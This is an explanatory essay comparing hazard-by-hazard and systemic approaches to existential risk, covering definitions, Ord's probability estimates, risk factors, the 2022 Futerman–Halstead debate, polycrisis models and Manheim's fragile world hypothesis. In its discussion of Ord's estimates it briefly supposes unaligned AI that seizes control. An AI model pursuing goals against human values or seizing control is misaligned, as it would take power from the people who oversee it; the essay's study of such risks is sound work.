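# Systems thinking and complexity approaches in existential risk research: what they add and how to make them falsifiable

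## Existential risk and complex systems: the terms of the debate

Existential risk is the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Researchers study dangers such as nuclear war, engineered pandemics, climate change, asteroid impacts and advanced artificial intelligence (AI). A common approach, hazard-by-hazard analysis, is to estimate how likely each danger is to end in disaster and then work on the worst. Some researchers think this approach misses a large part of the risk, because the world's food, finance, transport and political systems depend on one another in ways that let a moderate shock in one place cause severe damage elsewhere. Their alternative, systemic analysis, explains catastrophic risk by the interactions, feedbacks and vulnerabilities of the global system as well as by its hazards. Critics reply that claims about complexity are easy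 to make and hard to test.

Some of this quarrel is about facts and some of it is about words.

### What counts as existential

The standard definition comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. *Existential Risks* (2002) defines a risk as existential if the bad outcome would either annihilate intelligent life that began on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". Bostrom classed a conventional world war, or a Nazi-style empire that lasted a decade, as "endurable", meaning only that humanity could eventually recover. He kept the requirement of permanence when he reworded the definition in *Existential Risk* (2013). So a collapse of civilisation followed by recovery is not an existential catastrophe on this definition, however many people die in it.

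In 2015, Owen Cotton-Barratt and Toby Ord proposed another test, as Beard and Torres (2024) recount in *Ripples on the Great Sea of Life*, a history of the field. They count an event as existential if it causes the loss of a large fraction of expected value, which is the average value of all possible futures, weighted by probability. Suppose civilisation collapses and the survivors have a 30% chance of rebuilding it. If a world that never rebuilds is worth almost nothing by comparison, the collapse has destroyed about 70% of expected value. By this test it is existential as soon as it happens, even if the survivors later rebuild. Bostrom's definition, read literally, doesn't settle whether the collapse was existential until they have either rebuilt or failed for good. If the chance of rebuilding were 95%, the expected loss would be about 5%, which few people would call a large fraction. Greaves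 (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, discusses whether to judge by how things turn out or by the prospects at the time, whether to measure lost value or lost potential, and what kind of probabilities to use.

Other authors drop permanence altogether. Futerman (2022), in *Beyond Simple Existential Risk*, a talk that set off much of the debate, took over a definition from S. J. Beard and colleagues that covers extinction, civilisational collapse and any major catastrophe that people commonly associate with them. Ord, whose book *The Precipice* puts probabilities on the main existential risks, answered with two numbers for climate change. He gave a 0.1% chance of existential catastrophe in his own strict sense, the loss of almost all of humanity's long-term potential. For a deep collapse of civilisation he gave something like 1%, and he expected humanity to recover from most such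 collapses. One person, looking at one body of evidence, moves his estimate tenfold when he changes the definition. (Both figures are personal judgements. Another commenter thought 1% too high.)

Global catastrophic risk is a wider category, defined without reference to recovery. *Systemic contributions to global catastrophic risk* (Arnscheidt, Beard and colleagues, 2025) defines it as the risk of a catastrophic loss of life and well-being on a global scale. The paper gives the death of 10% of humanity, or about 800 million people today, as a rough guide to scale rather than a strict threshold. The category includes both extinction and global collapse. The paper avoids the term "existential risk" because using it requires a value judgement about which outcomes are about as bad as extinction.

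People's values do influence which definition they favour. If the worst thing about extinction is the loss of all future generations, then recovery makes an enormous difference, because it saves most of them. Karin Kuhlemann, a lawyer and philosophy researcher whose work Beard and Torres discuss, instead thinks such a catastrophe is bad because it harms the people alive at the time. On her view, there is little difference between an existential catastrophe and a merely enormous one.

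The definition of existential risk determines how much systemic researchers have to prove. The disasters they describe develop through famine, war, displacement and failing institutions, and many end in a collapse with survivors. Under the broad definition, researchers need only show that such a collapse could happen. Under Bostrom's, they must also show that the survivors would never recover, and Arnscheidt and colleagues themselves say it is unclear whether they would. Two people can therefore agree about every step from drought to war to collapse and still disagree about whether it is an existential risk.

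### Hazard, exposure and vulnerability

In Futerman's example, someone with a peanut allergy walks into a room where there is a peanut. The peanut is the hazard, the thing that directly threatens harm. The allergy is the vulnerability, the property of the person that determines how much damage a given hazard does. Being in the same room is the exposure, the contact between the hazard and what it can harm. Most people could eat the peanut safely, so you would learn very little about the danger by studying only peanuts. Removing the peanut, treating the allergy or leaving the room would each reduce the danger.

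At the global scale, the terms overlap a little. Air routes, for example, can turn a local outbreak of disease into a pandemic, and one could call them either a vulnerability or a source of exposure. Arnscheidt and colleagues count such cases as vulnerability. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations body that assesses climate science, adds responses to the list because what people do about a danger can make it worse. For example, when food prices jump and governments restrict trade to protect their own supply, prices usually rise further.

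Arnscheidt and colleagues judge that early research on global catastrophe often treated risk as roughly the same thing as hazard. An asteroid researcher, for example, would ask how often rocks of a given size hit the Earth. It takes different expertise to answer the separate question of how a world dependent on a few staple grains and shipping lanes would cope with the impact.

### Complex systems

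A complicated system, such as a jet engine, is intricate and few people understand it, but an engineer who knows the parts and how they fit together can predict what the whole will do. In a complex system, the overall behaviour arises from interactions among the parts, and nobody can predict it from the parts alone. For example, a traffic jam can form on an open motorway because one driver brakes and the drivers behind brake harder, which nobody could discover by examining a single car. Ecosystems, economies and food systems are complex in this sense.

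Feedback is the effect of a system's state on itself. Damping feedback counteracts a change, as when a thermostat turns off the heating in a room that is too warm and the temperature comes back down. Reinforcing feedback amplifies a change, as when a microphone picks up a faint hum from its own loudspeaker and the hum grows into a howl. Mathematicians call damping feedback "negative" and reinforcing feedback "positive", but these terms don't mean bad and good, since damping feedback can hold a system in a bad state and reinforcing feedback can move it towards a good one.

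In a cascade, one failure causes further failures. For example, a power cut can turn off traffic lights, causing traffic jams that delay an ambulance on its way to an unrelated accident.

A tipping point is a threshold beyond which a small further change causes a large, self-sustaining shift. If you lean back slightly in a chair, it settles forward again when you stop pushing. Past a certain angle, one more slight push tips it over, and it stays down when the push stops.

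Cascades and tipping points can both make a hazard do much more damage than its direct impact, a process Arnscheidt and colleagues call amplification. They illustrate it on a small scale with the container ship *Ever Given*, which blocked the Suez Canal in March 2021 and cost billions of dollars in lost trade income. Amplification does not require a tipping point. There was none in this case, and trade through the canal resumed once the ship was moved.

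Both sides of the debate use these notions. Many of the people who study hazards one at a time worry about an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems improve AI systems faster and faster, an example of reinforcing feedback past a threshold. Futerman himself makes this point, and cautions against exaggerating the difference between the two approaches. People disagree about how much of the total risk such processes account for, and whether anyone can estimate it.

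### From lists of hazards to global systems

The study of existential risk began with scientists alarmed by their own subjects. Veterans of the Manhattan Project founded the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in 1945, and ten years later Bertrand Russell and Albert Einstein signed a warning that hydrogen bombs might end the human race. In the 1980s Carl Sagan and others worked out how a nuclear war might lead to famine. Soot from burning cities would rise into the stratosphere and block sunlight, and harvests would fail. Beard and Torres call this kind of reasoning the "etiological approach", after the medical word for the study of causes. A researcher picks a trigger, traces how it could lead to disaster and looks for a point at which to intervene. Beard and Torres grant that this approach gave the field a well-defined programme, but they object that it works only where a small number of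 routes lead to disaster and a fairly simple model can capture them.

They date the field proper to Bostrom's 2002 paper and divide later work into three waves. Bostrom and the first wave drew on transhumanism, the view that people should use technology to exceed their biological limits, and on a form of utilitarianism that considers a larger happy population better. Bostrom sorted existential risks by outcome, such as sudden extinction or permanent stagnation, but the methods stayed etiological, or focused on causes. *Global Catastrophic Risks*, the collection he edited with the astrophysicist Milan Ćirković, has separate parts for risks from nature, unintended consequences and hostile acts.

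The second wave came with effective altruism, a movement that took shape after 2009 and tries to work out how to do the most good with limited resources. Its members brought money, subjective probabilities and surveys of experts. They also tended to rank problems by importance, tractability and neglect, which is much easier when the problems are separate.

In the third wave, the unit of analysis changed. In 2014, Seth Baum and Itsuki Handoh combined the study of existential risk with planetary boundaries, which are proposed safe limits on environmental change, and asked how likely humanity was to cross a damaging threshold in its own systems. Shahar Avin and colleagues at Cambridge published a classification in 2018 based on which critical system fails, how the failure spreads around the world, and why people did not prevent or contain it. Hin-Yan Liu, Kristian Lauta and Matthijs Maas drew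 on the concepts of vulnerability and exposure from disaster studies to argue that a sufficiently vulnerable civilisation could succumb to a shock that was not existential in itself. Manheim suggested in *The Fragile World Hypothesis* that such possibilities had received less attention because a single named catastrophe is easier to picture than interacting failures.

Beard and Torres have a stake in this tidy story. Beard co-authored the framework by Arnscheidt and colleagues, and Torres's work appears among the examples of the third wave. They also note that the Club of Rome's report *The Limits to Growth* modelled the whole global system in 1972, thirty years before the field had a name. This fits their sequence badly, because it makes systems thinking about catastrophe older than the lists it supposedly came to correct. Beard and Torres do acknowledge that the waves are not schools, that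 many researchers have moved between them, and that no wave replaced the one before. When they wrote, effective altruists still made up a large portion of the field and perhaps most of it. Effective altruist support had also helped to found the Cambridge centre where Avin and his colleagues did their work.

### The exchange of 2022

In November 2022 Gideon Futerman, who was studying how solar geoengineering might affect existential risk, posted the script of a talk he had given at an effective altruism conference in Rotterdam. He contrasted a "simple" paradigm, in which researchers look for the biggest hazards and the best ways to stop them, with a "complex" one, in which risk comes mostly from a fragile, interconnected world. As a sign that the simple paradigm was dominant, he pointed to the conference's networking app, which had two categories for AI and one each for nuclear security, climate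 change and biosecurity, but none for systemic risk or vulnerability. He compared the simple paradigm to Newtonian physics, useful but incomplete, and asked the movement to fund several approaches side by side, a position known as pluralism.

Most of the positions in the wider debate appeared in the comments. Ord liked having both approaches but preferred to start simple and add complexity only to fix a glaring fault. David Manheim thought people who worked on existential risk already knew the world was complex. Haydn Belfield, however, saw practical value in considering vulnerability, and gave the example of New Zealand, which grows plenty of food but moves it by road and has closed its only oil refinery. Martijn Klop warned that appeals to complexity risk being unfalsifiable, that is, compatible with any observation.

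The longest argument, which ran into January 2023, was with John Halstead, who had written a large report that rated climate change a minor existential risk. Halstead asked for an estimate, and Futerman, who doubted that such estimates mean much, said that climate change might add anything from less than 0.01 to 2 percentage points to overall existential risk. Ord's strict 0.1% is within that range. They disagreed more about what to conclude when nobody can describe a convincing path to catastrophe. Halstead took the failure to find one after six years of looking as evidence that the risk is small. Futerman thought that ruling out a danger in a poorly understood system takes far more than that.

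Neither man changed the other's mind in the comment thread. Apart from their differences over definitions, three questions remain. What does systemic analysis explain or predict that hazard-by-hazard analysis does not? Could any observation show a systemic claim to be wrong? What would a government or funder who accepted such a claim do differently?

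## The case for analysing one hazard at a time

Analysing existential risk one hazard at a time helps people decide which of many possible dangers to work on first when money and researchers are scarce. Analysts name the hazards, trace a causal path from each to extinction or permanent collapse, and estimate how likely that outcome is. Then they rank the hazards by size, tractability (how much extra effort would help) and neglect (how little effort others already make). Toby Ord's *The Precipice* is the best-known example.

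### From a list to a ranking

Ord traced one such path, for exploding stars, in *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity’s potential futures* (2020), a podcast interview by the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours. Radiation from a nearby supernova would set off chemical reactions in the atmosphere that produce nitrogen oxides. These would damage the ozone layer, letting more ultraviolet light reach the ground. The star would have to be within about 30 light years. Perhaps a thousand stars are in that range, and none of them looks close to exploding. Even if one did explode, people could stay indoors and farm with automated tractors. Ord concluded that the risk is very low, and a critic can check each step of his reasoning.

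Ord also uses humanity's survival so far to estimate a limit on the total risk from natural hazards, including undiscovered ones. *Homo sapiens* has survived for about 2,000 centuries. If natural hazards had a 1% chance of wiping us out in each century, the chance of surviving this long would be 0.99 to the power of 2,000, or about 2 in a billion. Ord infers that the natural risk is below about 1 in 2,000 per century. The argument doesn't cover nuclear weapons, which are less than a century old. Ord already takes interconnection into account when he sorts the hazards. He doesn't apply the argument to naturally arising pandemics, because people now travel and trade so much that an outbreak could spread further than it once did.

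For the human-made hazards, Ord relies on judgement. In *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates*, MichaelA discusses the book's table of estimates for the next 100 years. Ord gives 1 in 10 for "unaligned artificial intelligence", roughly AI whose goals conflict with human values, and 1 in 1,000 each for nuclear war, climate change and other environmental damage. His total is 1 in 6. Ord warns that each figure could easily be three times too high or too low, and MichaelA thinks even that is too confident. MichaelA also couldn't tell whether the AI figure covers only a system that seizes control, or also people who misuse AI and societies that gradually hand power to it. A hazard can therefore be hard to define, even before anyone estimates its probability.

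Ord puts the risk above zero even when he can't find a path to catastrophe. He told 80,000 Hours that his figure for climate change comes mainly from the possibility of a mechanism nobody has noticed. Nuclear winter went unnoticed in the same way until 1982 or 1983, although nuclear weapons had existed since 1945 and people often worried that they might end the world.

The table also gives 1 in 30 for "unforeseen" anthropogenic risks, meaning human-made dangers nobody has thought of yet. That is about 33 times Ord's figure for nuclear war. Another 1 in 50 covers a mixed group that includes nanotechnology, dystopias and radical scientific experiments. The two entries come to about 5%, nearly a third of his total. Futerman cited the 1 in 30 in his talk as a sign that Ord, too, thinks the future is unpredictable. He was right about that, but it's hard to know what to do about a danger with no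 description. MichaelA suggests broad measures, such as helping institutions make better decisions.

Ord ranks hazards by multiplying their importance, measured in percentage points of existential risk, by their tractability and neglectedness. This gives a very rough idea of how much good extra effort would do. The ranking can differ a lot from one based on size alone, because a large hazard may already have thousands of people working on it, or nobody may know how to reduce it. Ord adds that some opportunities are a hundred times better than others, so a person with the right skills might sensibly choose a hazard lower on the list.

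Researchers who assess each hazard separately can revise one assessment without redoing the rest. In *The Precipice revisited*, Ord (2024) reassessed four hazards and judged that the risk from climate change was falling and that the risk from nuclear war had risen since Russia invaded Ukraine. Ord gives two separate reasons for optimism about climate change. People have kept emissions below what they would otherwise have been, which lowered the risk. Scientists have also found that temperatures are less sensitive to emissions than they had feared, which means the risk was always lower than it seemed.

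The estimates are the weakest part of the procedure. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, the blogger titotal describes a survey in which AI experts' estimates of the chance of extinction within five years ranged from 1 in 100 billion to 1 in 10. AI as Normal Technology's *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* argues that policy should not rely on such estimates.

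Ranking such estimates adds another error, known as the optimizer's curse. Suppose ten hazards each have a true probability of 1 in 10,000, and each estimate is equally likely to be ten times too high or ten times too low. The estimate for the top-ranked hazard will almost certainly be ten times too high. Wider errors increase the exaggeration. *Are top existential risk estimates 50,000 times too high?* (titotal, 2026) presents a simple model in which the estimate for the top threat is typically more than 50,000 times too high, though titotal calls the result highly uncertain.

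This is a good reason to distrust the top figure in any such table, including Ord's 1 in 10, but a much weaker reason to prefer systemic analysis. Comparing weak points in the global system, such as food and finance, also requires ranking uncertain estimates, and a funder who refuses to rank anything still has to decide where to spend the money.

### Risk factors

Critics sometimes write as if hazard-by-hazard analysts ignored everything that isn't a hazard. Ord doesn't. He calls something an existential risk if it could itself destroy humanity or its long-term potential, and a risk factor if it raises the total risk, even when it could not do the destroying. To measure a factor, he imagines pressing a button that removes it from the coming century and asks how far the total would fall:

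size of the factor = total risk as things are − total risk with the factor removed

His main example is war between great powers. He guesses that ruling out such a war would remove about a tenth of all existential risk. A tenth of his 1 in 6 estimate of total risk is 1 in 60, or about 1.7 percentage points. He puts the risk from asteroids far below 1%, so by his figures someone who eases tension between China and America may be working on a much larger problem than an asteroid researcher. Ord told 80,000 Hours that effective altruists tended to admire the asteroid researcher but not to recognise the peacemaker as one of their own.

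The sizes of different factors may not add up to their combined size, because factors overlap. Suppose 2 percentage points of risk come from scenarios that require both a war and a global harvest failure. Preventing either one would remove those 2 points, so each factor has a size of 2 points, but preventing both would still remove only 2.

Hazards still matter in this scheme, because a risk factor does most of its harm by making the biggest ones worse. Raising a risk by a tenth adds a full percentage point if the risk was 1 in 10, but only a thousandth of a point if it was 1 in 10,000. Ord suggested that even a moderate amount of climate change might strain governments enough to raise the risk from AI or engineered pandemics by about a tenth, though he said he was only sketching numbers. He was more doubtful about two catastrophes striking together, since the chance of both is tiny unless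 they are correlated. In the 2022 thread, John Halstead argued that bioweapons and AI could set off cascades too, so he saw no reason why thinking about cascades should change which causes take priority.

Ord called his own idea of risk factors dangerous. Almost anything worth doing, such as improving education, probably lowers existential risk a little, so people who think in risk factors may persuade themselves that whatever they already wanted to work on counts, and drift from neglected problems to popular ones. He feared that the field would stay too insular without the concept, but might become too diffuse with it. The button test gives some protection because people who want to work on education have to say how much the total risk would fall, and how much of that fall one more person could bring about, rather than only show that education matters.

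### Why start with a simple model?

In his reply to *Beyond Simple Existential Risk*, Ord accepted that the world is as complex as Futerman said, but denied that this settles which model to use. Every model leaves things out, and a more complex one is usually more accurate in some respect, so the choice depends on whether the extra accuracy makes up for a model that is harder to use, harder to explain and more prone to overfitting.

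Overfitting means adjusting a model so closely to past data that it reproduces chance variation as well as the underlying pattern. Suppose you measure a sunflower once a week and get 10, 22, 29, 41 and 50 centimetres. The best straight line through these points misses some of them by up to a centimetre and a half, and predicts about 60 centimetres for the sixth week. A fourth-degree polynomial, which has more adjustable terms, can pass through all five points exactly because it fits your small measuring errors as well as the sunflower's growth. It predicts that the sunflower will shrink to 30 centimetres in the sixth week.

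The straight line also goes wrong if you extend it far enough, predicting a sunflower more than five metres tall after a year. That glaring fault shows that the model needs to include growth slowing down and stopping. Ord waits for a fault like this before he adds complexity.

His advice makes most sense where data are scarce, and nobody has any data on modern global collapses. A model of the world's food, trade and politics may have dozens of adjustable links, and someone could tune them to reproduce the last financial crisis without learning much about the next one. But scarce data also make his rule hard to apply. A researcher can measure a sunflower again next week, but may not discover a fault in a model of human extinction until it is too late to fix it. Researchers on both sides would have to test their models on smaller events, such as famines and pandemics, and then argue about whether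 the lessons apply to larger ones.

Ord also values simple models because other people can check them. The supernova argument takes a few sentences, and an astronomer who hears it can say where it fails. Ord thinks that people who work with complex models often gain better intuitions rather than arguments like this, and that colleagues can't assess those intuitions without spending a similar amount of time on the model. He was happy to wait for complex modellers to produce important results.

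Haydn Belfield, who mostly sided with Futerman, pointed out a practical advantage of analysing one hazard at a time. Government departments, academic fields and campaign groups tend to specialise by hazard. The academics, advocates and military officials who work on nuclear weapons barely talk to their counterparts in biological weapons. If you find a way to make nuclear war less likely, you know whom to tell, but there may be no official responsible for fixing a weakness that runs through food, shipping and finance. This advantage would hold even if Futerman were right about where the risk comes from. Belfield thought the complex approach might also bring in new allies, such as Defra, the British ministry responsible for food.

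### When a catastrophe needs several causes

Futerman mainly objects to the distinction between direct and indirect risks, which analysts use to decide which risks to list. He imagines a nuclear war that kills everyone except one person, who then trips on a rock and falls off a cliff, and asks whether the war or the rock was the direct risk. He admits that this example is absurd, since humanity was finished anyway. His serious example is a deadly pandemic that can spread only because of international trade. Governments respond by cutting transport, which combines with climate change to cause famines around the world. Together these causes lead to collapse and extinction, but none would have been enough alone, so it makes little sense to ask which was the direct one.

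He adds that analysts who rely on the distinction stop looking too soon. By his account, Halstead asked whether climate change could cause extinction itself, and then whether it contributed much to something else that could. Halstead answered no to both and rated the risk as minor. This approach would miss a longer chain, in which climate change weakens one thing, which weakens another. Halstead replied that much of his report was about such chains, including one from climate change through civil conflict and political instability to war between states.

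Ord's risk factors can resolve the first difficulty. Suppose Futerman's scenario accounts for 1 percentage point of existential risk, and that it can't happen without the pandemic, the trade links, the transport cuts and climate change. Removing any one of the four would eliminate that percentage point, so each has a size of 1 point, and nobody has to decide which was direct. Futerman's own estimate for climate change is in effect Ord's measure of a risk factor, since it is given in percentage points added to overall risk.

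The button does not help with the second difficulty. Estimating how far the total would fall without great-power war requires working out how war, trade, disease and new technology affect one another, and longer chains require modelling more of the system. Ord's figure of a tenth is a guess. *Modelling Great Power conflict as an existential risk factor* (poppinfresh, 2022) is the first of three planned posts meant to assess that factor more rigorously.

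An analyst who looks only at how a factor worsens the hazards already on the list will also miss a collapse that involves none of them, such as one that starts with failing trade and spreads through hunger and the breakdown of governments. It fits most naturally in Ord's table under the 1 in 30 for unforeseen risks, but a government can't use that number to decide which link in the system to strengthen.

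## The case that the global system itself produces the risk

Arnscheidt and colleagues argue that the links between food, trade, finance and government create much of the risk of global catastrophe, rather than merely passing it on. Their argument has five steps:

1. Most people depend on one connected global system.
2. That system creates many of its own hazards.
3. It can amplify a shock into a much larger disaster.
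4. Its vulnerability is rising.
5. A list of hazards therefore misses much of the risk.

The argument's steps are a mix of definitions, observations, and predictions about disasters nobody has seen. A definition can be unhelpful but not false, so critics have to challenge an observation or a prediction, and defenders can't count a definition as evidence.

### Hazards made inside the system

Arnscheidt and colleagues define the global system as the worldwide web of economic, political, social and cultural relations, including the people in it and the materials they extract and move. It is hard to dispute that most people need this system to stay alive, since most of humanity now depends on industrial fertiliser, farm machinery and high-yield crops. Arnscheidt and colleagues infer that the system affects almost every global catastrophic risk, including those that start outside it, such as asteroid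 impacts. They allow a few exceptions, such as vacuum collapse, a speculative event in physics that no society could survive.

The claim that the system creates its own hazards is partly a matter of definition too. If the system includes human activity, then anything people build comes from inside it. The claim also rests on the observation that most of the hazards usually listed are human-made. *What could go wrong?*, a post in an online literature review on societal collapse, describes a survey by Sepasspour of 31 books and 7 reports. The dangers these works mentioned most often were artificial intelligence, biotechnology, climate change, ecological collapse, nuclear weapons, pandemics, near-Earth objects and supervolcanoes. Only the last two are entirely independent of human activity. Ord also attributes nearly all existential risk to human-made hazards.

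Arnscheidt and colleagues also explain why people keep making things that endanger everyone. Part of their answer is that a few actors do most of it. Seventy-eight corporate and state fossil fuel producers are responsible for more than 70% of cumulative carbon dioxide emissions, and only nine states have nuclear weapons. But these actors also respond to incentives. A company makes money by selling oil, and a government believes that its warheads deter attack. Competition favours whatever helps the individual company or state, even if it harms the world. Successful companies can then protect this arrangement, as fossil fuel companies did by misleading the public about climate change for decades.

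If this explanation is right, people will keep creating new global hazards as long as the incentives stay the same, even if governments deal with every hazard on today's list.

The authors admit that talk of "the global system" can hide the people responsible. It is true that the system produces carbon dioxide, but saying so leaves out the 78 producers and might suggest that a subsistence farmer and an oil company are equally to blame. The authors say they don't mean to excuse anyone, and that future work should examine particular actors and parts of the system in more detail.

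### How a shock grows

To explain amplification, Arnscheidt and colleagues compare the global system to a ball resting in a valley. A hazard supplies only the push. If the push is hard enough to get the ball over the ridge, the far slope carries it down into another valley, which represents a global catastrophe. The system is more vulnerable if the first valley is shallow, the far slope is steep or conditions in the second valley are worse. Arnscheidt and colleagues call this picture vastly oversimplified and note that damage can also grow without a ridge. For example, important infrastructure is clustered near some volcanoes, so even a fairly small eruption there could disrupt trade or communications far away.

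Amplification has been observed, but the claim that it could turn a moderate shock into the death of a tenth of humanity is a prediction. The authors acknowledge that most of the research they draw on concerns smaller catastrophes.

The ball doesn't show where the push comes from or how trouble spreads from one system to another. *Synchronous failure* (Homer-Dixon, Walker and colleagues, 2015) partly fills these gaps by describing three patterns. In a "long fuse big bang", stress builds slowly until it exceeds a system's ability to cope, and the system changes abruptly. "Simultaneous stresses" combine within one system, sometimes causing damage that no single stress would cause alone, as an outbreak of malaria requires both the parasite and the mosquito. In a "ramifying cascade", a failure spreads through a tightly connected network.

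They find all three in the food crisis of 2008. Demand for food had been rising for years while good new farmland became scarcer and extra fertiliser brought smaller gains. Oil prices then rose steeply, which made farming more expensive and encouraged farmers to grow crops for fuel. Grain stocks were low, so a drought in Australia had an unusually large effect on prices. Brazil, India and Vietnam banned some food exports, which raised prices further. World food prices nearly doubled on average between 2006 and mid-2008, and riots broke out in dozens of poor countries.

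The high prices that caused hunger in the cities also helped to end the crisis by leading farmers to plant more. The following year, farmers in the main wheat- and maize-exporting countries grew 25% to 30% more. The case therefore shows both amplification and the damping feedback that limited it. Homer-Dixon and colleagues chose it after the event to illustrate their patterns, which is much easier than predicting a crisis.

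They do predict what they call synchronous failure, in which future crises spread faster and further, involve several systems at once, and have more of their roots in natural resources. They also consider outside help, which the ball in the valley leaves out. Societies in trouble have usually been able to draw on money, goods and knowledge from places that were not. The collapse of the Soviet Union, for example, left most of the world intact. If every region were in crisis at once, none would have much to spare for the others.

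One objection is that crises also make people inventive, and modern societies have better science and communications than any before them. Homer-Dixon and colleagues accept this and describe the century as a race between worsening problems and a growing ability to solve them. They said in 2015 that nobody could be sure of the result. Their answer is reasonable, but it means their three patterns alone can't show whether the world is becoming more dangerous.

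### When crises become a polycrisis

Thomas Homer-Dixon later worked on a broader model of how crises connect, described in *Global polycrisis* (Lawrence, Homer-Dixon and colleagues, 2024). The model starts with a single system. A stress is a slow process that weakens the system, such as rising debt. A trigger is a fast event, such as a bank failure. A crisis begins when the two together push the system out of its established equilibrium.

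A global polycrisis occurs when crises in several global systems are causally entangled and significantly worsen humanity's prospects. The word "causally" does most of the work. A war and an epidemic that happen in the same year are only bad luck unless one affects the other or they have a shared cause. Lawrence and colleagues describe three such connections:

- **Common stresses:** one slow process weakens several systems, as climate change can weaken both farming and public health.
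- **Domino effects:** a crisis in one system sets off a crisis in another.
- **Feedbacks between systems:** crises make each other worse. The authors' example is economic turmoil, nationalist authoritarianism and failing international cooperation, which might reinforce one another until they end in mass violence.

This account of how trouble spreads from system to system is more detailed than the one Arnscheidt and colleagues give, and it requires researchers to demonstrate that a crisis is entangled. It also defines a crisis by harm that has happened, so the Cuban Missile Crisis does not count as one, because the nuclear war it threatened never came.

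Some critics object that the term "polycrisis" hides the capitalist interests they hold responsible, and others that crises have always overlapped. Lawrence and colleagues answer that a clear definition makes the word useful for research, whoever else uses it. But their definition doesn't specify exactly how much harm a polycrisis must cause, and they acknowledge that the threshold is ambiguous. The pandemic, the war in Ukraine and climate change could together qualify as a polycrisis even if they were very unlikely to kill a tenth of humanity. So evidence that the world is in a polycrisis isn't enough to show that it faces a global catastrophe.

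### Is the world becoming more vulnerable?

Arnscheidt and colleagues point to three trends. The world is more interconnected. Airlines carried about 2 billion passengers in 2000 and 4 billion in 2019, which gives a new disease more ways to spread. The world is also less diverse, with more of its food coming from a few staple grains, companies and countries. Finally, it depends more on technology that no single person fully understands. For example, Americans couldn't buy new cars when there was a shortage of computer chips made on the other side of the world.

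The authors list the benefits of each trend. Trade lets a region with a bad harvest buy food elsewhere, and high-yield crops feed people whom older varieties could not. The authors think the trends protect the world against small shocks while exposing it to large ones. They borrow a comparison with a hundred ladders leaning against a wall. If you tie the ladders together, each is much less likely to fall, but if they do fall, they all fall at once.

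These trends have been observed, but the claim that they raise the overall risk of global catastrophe is a prediction that needs support from network models and records of past crises. Air travel figures show only that the connections exist. Pandemic risk could fall even if passenger numbers doubled, provided vaccines and surveillance improved fast enough.

Manheim's fragile world hypothesis is a stronger prediction that if technological development continues indefinitely, systems will become so fragile that a shock large enough to cause complete collapse is almost certain. He developed it in response to Bostrom, who compared inventions to balls drawn from an urn and warned that one might be a black ball that destroys the civilisation that draws it. Manheim thinks that even without a black ball, civilisation could collapse because useful inventions that are harmless individually depend on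 each other.

He begins with a simple formula. If a system needs every one of its N parts, and part *i* fails independently with probability *Fᵢ*, then

probability that the system fails = 1 − (1 − F₁)(1 − F₂) … (1 − F_N)

A system that needs ten parts, each with a 1% chance of failing in a given year, has about a 10% chance of failing that year. If it needs a hundred such parts, the chance is 63%, although each part is just as reliable. Manheim compares an old family farm, which needed a family, a blacksmith and some draft animals, with a modern one that may also need satellites, microchips and remote servers. A farmer who lost a horse could borrow a neighbour's, but a failed server might stop irrigation on thousands of farms at once.

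The hypothesis depends on people building too few backups as systems become more complex. By the same formula, giving each of the hundred parts an equally reliable backup that fails independently lowers the chance that the system fails from 63% to about 1%. Manheim doubts that people will build enough backups, partly because a company pays their full cost while the benefit is shared with everyone who depends on the company. Many backups are also less independent than they look. After the 2011 tsunami in Japan, carmakers discovered that all their suppliers of metallic paint bought pigment from the same factory, which the tsunami had shut down.

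Manheim adds that moderate investment in safety could make the eventual failure worse. When a system fails often, people notice its weaknesses and keep the older methods available. If safety measures make failures rare, people keep building on top of the system, scrap the old equipment and lose the workers who knew how to use it, so they may have nothing simpler to return to when it does fail.

Manheim is unusually clear about what would refute his hypothesis. It fails if new technology favours robustness in every critical field, if resources become so plentiful that backups are cheap, or if weaknesses become easy to find in advance. Researchers can check these trends long before any collapse. The prediction itself is harder to test because it has no date. Even a steady 0.1% annual chance of collapse makes collapse nearly certain eventually, since the chance of avoiding it for 10,000 years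 is less than 1 in 20,000. So Manheim needs to show that fragility is rising, and how fast.

### Vulnerabilities people choose

Manheim's fragile systems are mostly by-products of efficiency. Liu, Lauta and Maas (2024), in *Governing Boring Apocalypses*, which they first presented at a conference in 2016, look at how far people are responsible for their own vulnerability. They borrow three ideas from law:

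- **Omission:** people fail to build a defence, such as food supplies that would survive a volcanic winter.
- **Negligence:** people act without enough care, as when farmers around the world plant such similar crops that one engineered disease could destroy most of them.
- **Intention:** people keep a weakness on purpose. An intelligence service may discover a flaw in the software that runs power stations and keep it secret, so that it can attack a rival's power stations later.

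They keep a separate category for vulnerabilities that come with existing, such as the human need for air. The legal categories restore some of the human responsibility that Arnscheidt and colleagues worry about losing. For example, nuclear powers accept some danger of accidental war because a weapon that could never go off would not deter anyone, so it would be a mistake to treat that danger as a design fault.

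Liu and colleagues write risk as hazard × vulnerability × exposure. Taken literally, this implies that halving vulnerability would halve the risk, which nobody has measured. The formula is more useful as a reminder that risk requires all three factors. Liu and colleagues themselves say the formula matters little for hazards so extreme that no preparation would help.

Liu and colleagues draw on history to argue that a shock need not be existential in itself. Historians have found that some civilisations declined slowly, through many interacting problems. Liu and colleagues call the modern equivalent a "boring apocalypse" because it might involve no single dramatic event. They fear that governments would feel safe after fixing the spectacular hazards and stop looking for others. That a boring apocalypse could be permanent is a separate prediction, and past collapses provide limited evidence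 about it because people elsewhere survived them.

### Latent risk

Some dangers stay dormant until circumstances change. Arnscheidt and colleagues call this latent risk, the last of the four parts of their framework, after hazards, amplification and vulnerability. Their example is stratospheric aerosol injection, a proposal to cool the planet by putting reflective particles into the upper atmosphere. If a war or an economic collapse stopped the injections, the warming they had been suppressing could arrive very quickly, which researchers call termination shock.

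Two of the earlier frameworks include the same termination shock under other names. Avin and colleagues list it among catastrophe scenarios, alongside asteroids and pandemics, and Liu and colleagues classify dependence on the injections as a vulnerability. All three groups agree about the physics, and Arnscheidt and colleagues concede that latent risk could be described as hazards and vulnerabilities that interact over time, so the new category is a choice of definition. It is useful because it prompts people to ask how today's decisions would affect a world already in trouble.

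The authors are most concerned about the period after a global collapse. The Industrial Revolution may have depended on a reinforcing feedback loop in which each new source of energy helped people obtain more. Survivors who had lost advanced technology might be unable to repeat it, because earlier generations would have burned most of the easily reached coal and oil. They could collect metal from ruined cities instead of mining it, though.

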